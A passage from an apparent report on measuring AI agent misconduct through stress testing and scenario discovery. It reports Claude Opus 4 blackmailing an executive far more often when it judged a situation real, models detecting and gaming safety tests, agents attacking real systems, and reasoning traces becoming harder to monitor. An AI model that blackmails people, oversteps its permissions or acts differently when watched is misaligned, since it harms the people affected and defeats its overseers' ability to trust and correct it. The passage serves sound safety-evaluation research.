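The third cut isn't worth making. It raises density by only 4 points, and the gap between 42 and 34 runs could easily be due to chance. The team would stop at two conditions and describe the threat as an agent that can't finish its task within the rules and has no list of permitted systems. That description is specific enough to build a more realistic test around. Adding the list may also be an easy fix, since it cuts misconduct on impossible tasks from 38 to 7 per cent.

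A language model may behave well in one run and badly in the next, whereas a simple simulation model gives the same result every time it runs the same future. Even inside the final box, the agent behaves properly 62 per cent of the time. Density is therefore the rate of misconduct inside the box, and the team needs repeated runs to estimate it.

The team can study a failure that would otherwise be very rare by creating the dangerous conditions on purpose. For example, a random sample of 800 of Anthropic's 141,006 cybersecurity runs would very probably have missed all three incidents the company found in its July review.

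Adaptive stress testing and PRIM would work best on separate sets of runs. The stress test is designed to find failures, so a box drawn from its runs would have a misleadingly high density. A team could use the stress test to discover which features matter, then vary those features evenly in new runs and apply PRIM to the results.

With ten two-way features, running every combination 100 times would take 102,400 runs, so the team would have to test a sample of them. It should also vary the wording, because Ziosi and colleagues note that small differences in prompts can change results greatly. The team has to repeat the runs for every new model, because a list of permitted systems that restrained one model may not restrain the next, but it can reuse the scripts.

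### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In a variant of the blackmail study, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was in a test.

Such suspicion is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings by the lab Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost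 no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

The effect on a measured rate could be large. If Claude Opus 4 had concluded that it was in a test in 96 per cent of runs, and its behaviour had followed the same pattern, the overall blackmail rate would have been about 8 per cent. A team that took this figure at face value would underestimate the rate in apparently real situations by a factor of more than six. (The comparison is rough, because the runs that seemed real to the model may have differed in other ways.)

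A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also distort PRIM's box. Models are more likely to suspect a test in strange situations, and may behave better when they do, so PRIM might pick out the conditions that look most realistic and miss more dangerous ones that look staged. The team can treat suspicion as another factor by adding or removing signs of a test and recording whether the model mentions them. But if a model is suspicious in nearly every run, the team will have few unsuspicious runs to compare.

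A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make it behave worse as well as better. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and attacked them. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid, so testers can't correct for suspicion just by raising every measured rate of harmful behavior.

Testers often rely on the reasoning text a model writes before it acts to learn whether it suspects it is being watched. That text may become less useful for this purpose. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If a model stops writing down its suspicions, the team can't tell whether it behaves well out of habit or because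 it thinks it is being watched.

### From a failure rate to harm

The 12.5 per cent in the invented example comes from the team's decision to run every combination equally often. In real use, most tasks might be possible within the rules and come with a list of permitted systems. If 98 per cent of tasks were like that and 2 per cent fell in PRIM's box, the agent would misbehave in about 1.7 per cent of tasks. The box would stay the same, just as the even plan's failure line stayed in place when the range of futures changed.

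The 1.7 per cent figure is only a rate of misconduct, and the harm depends on what the agent can reach and whether anyone stops it. An agent that opens the wrong folder a thousand times may do less damage than one that shuts down a hospital's network once. To compare this threat with criminals' use of AI, the team would need to estimate the harm per incident and the number of tasks agents carry out. AI companies have some usage data that would help, but Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies disclose little of it.
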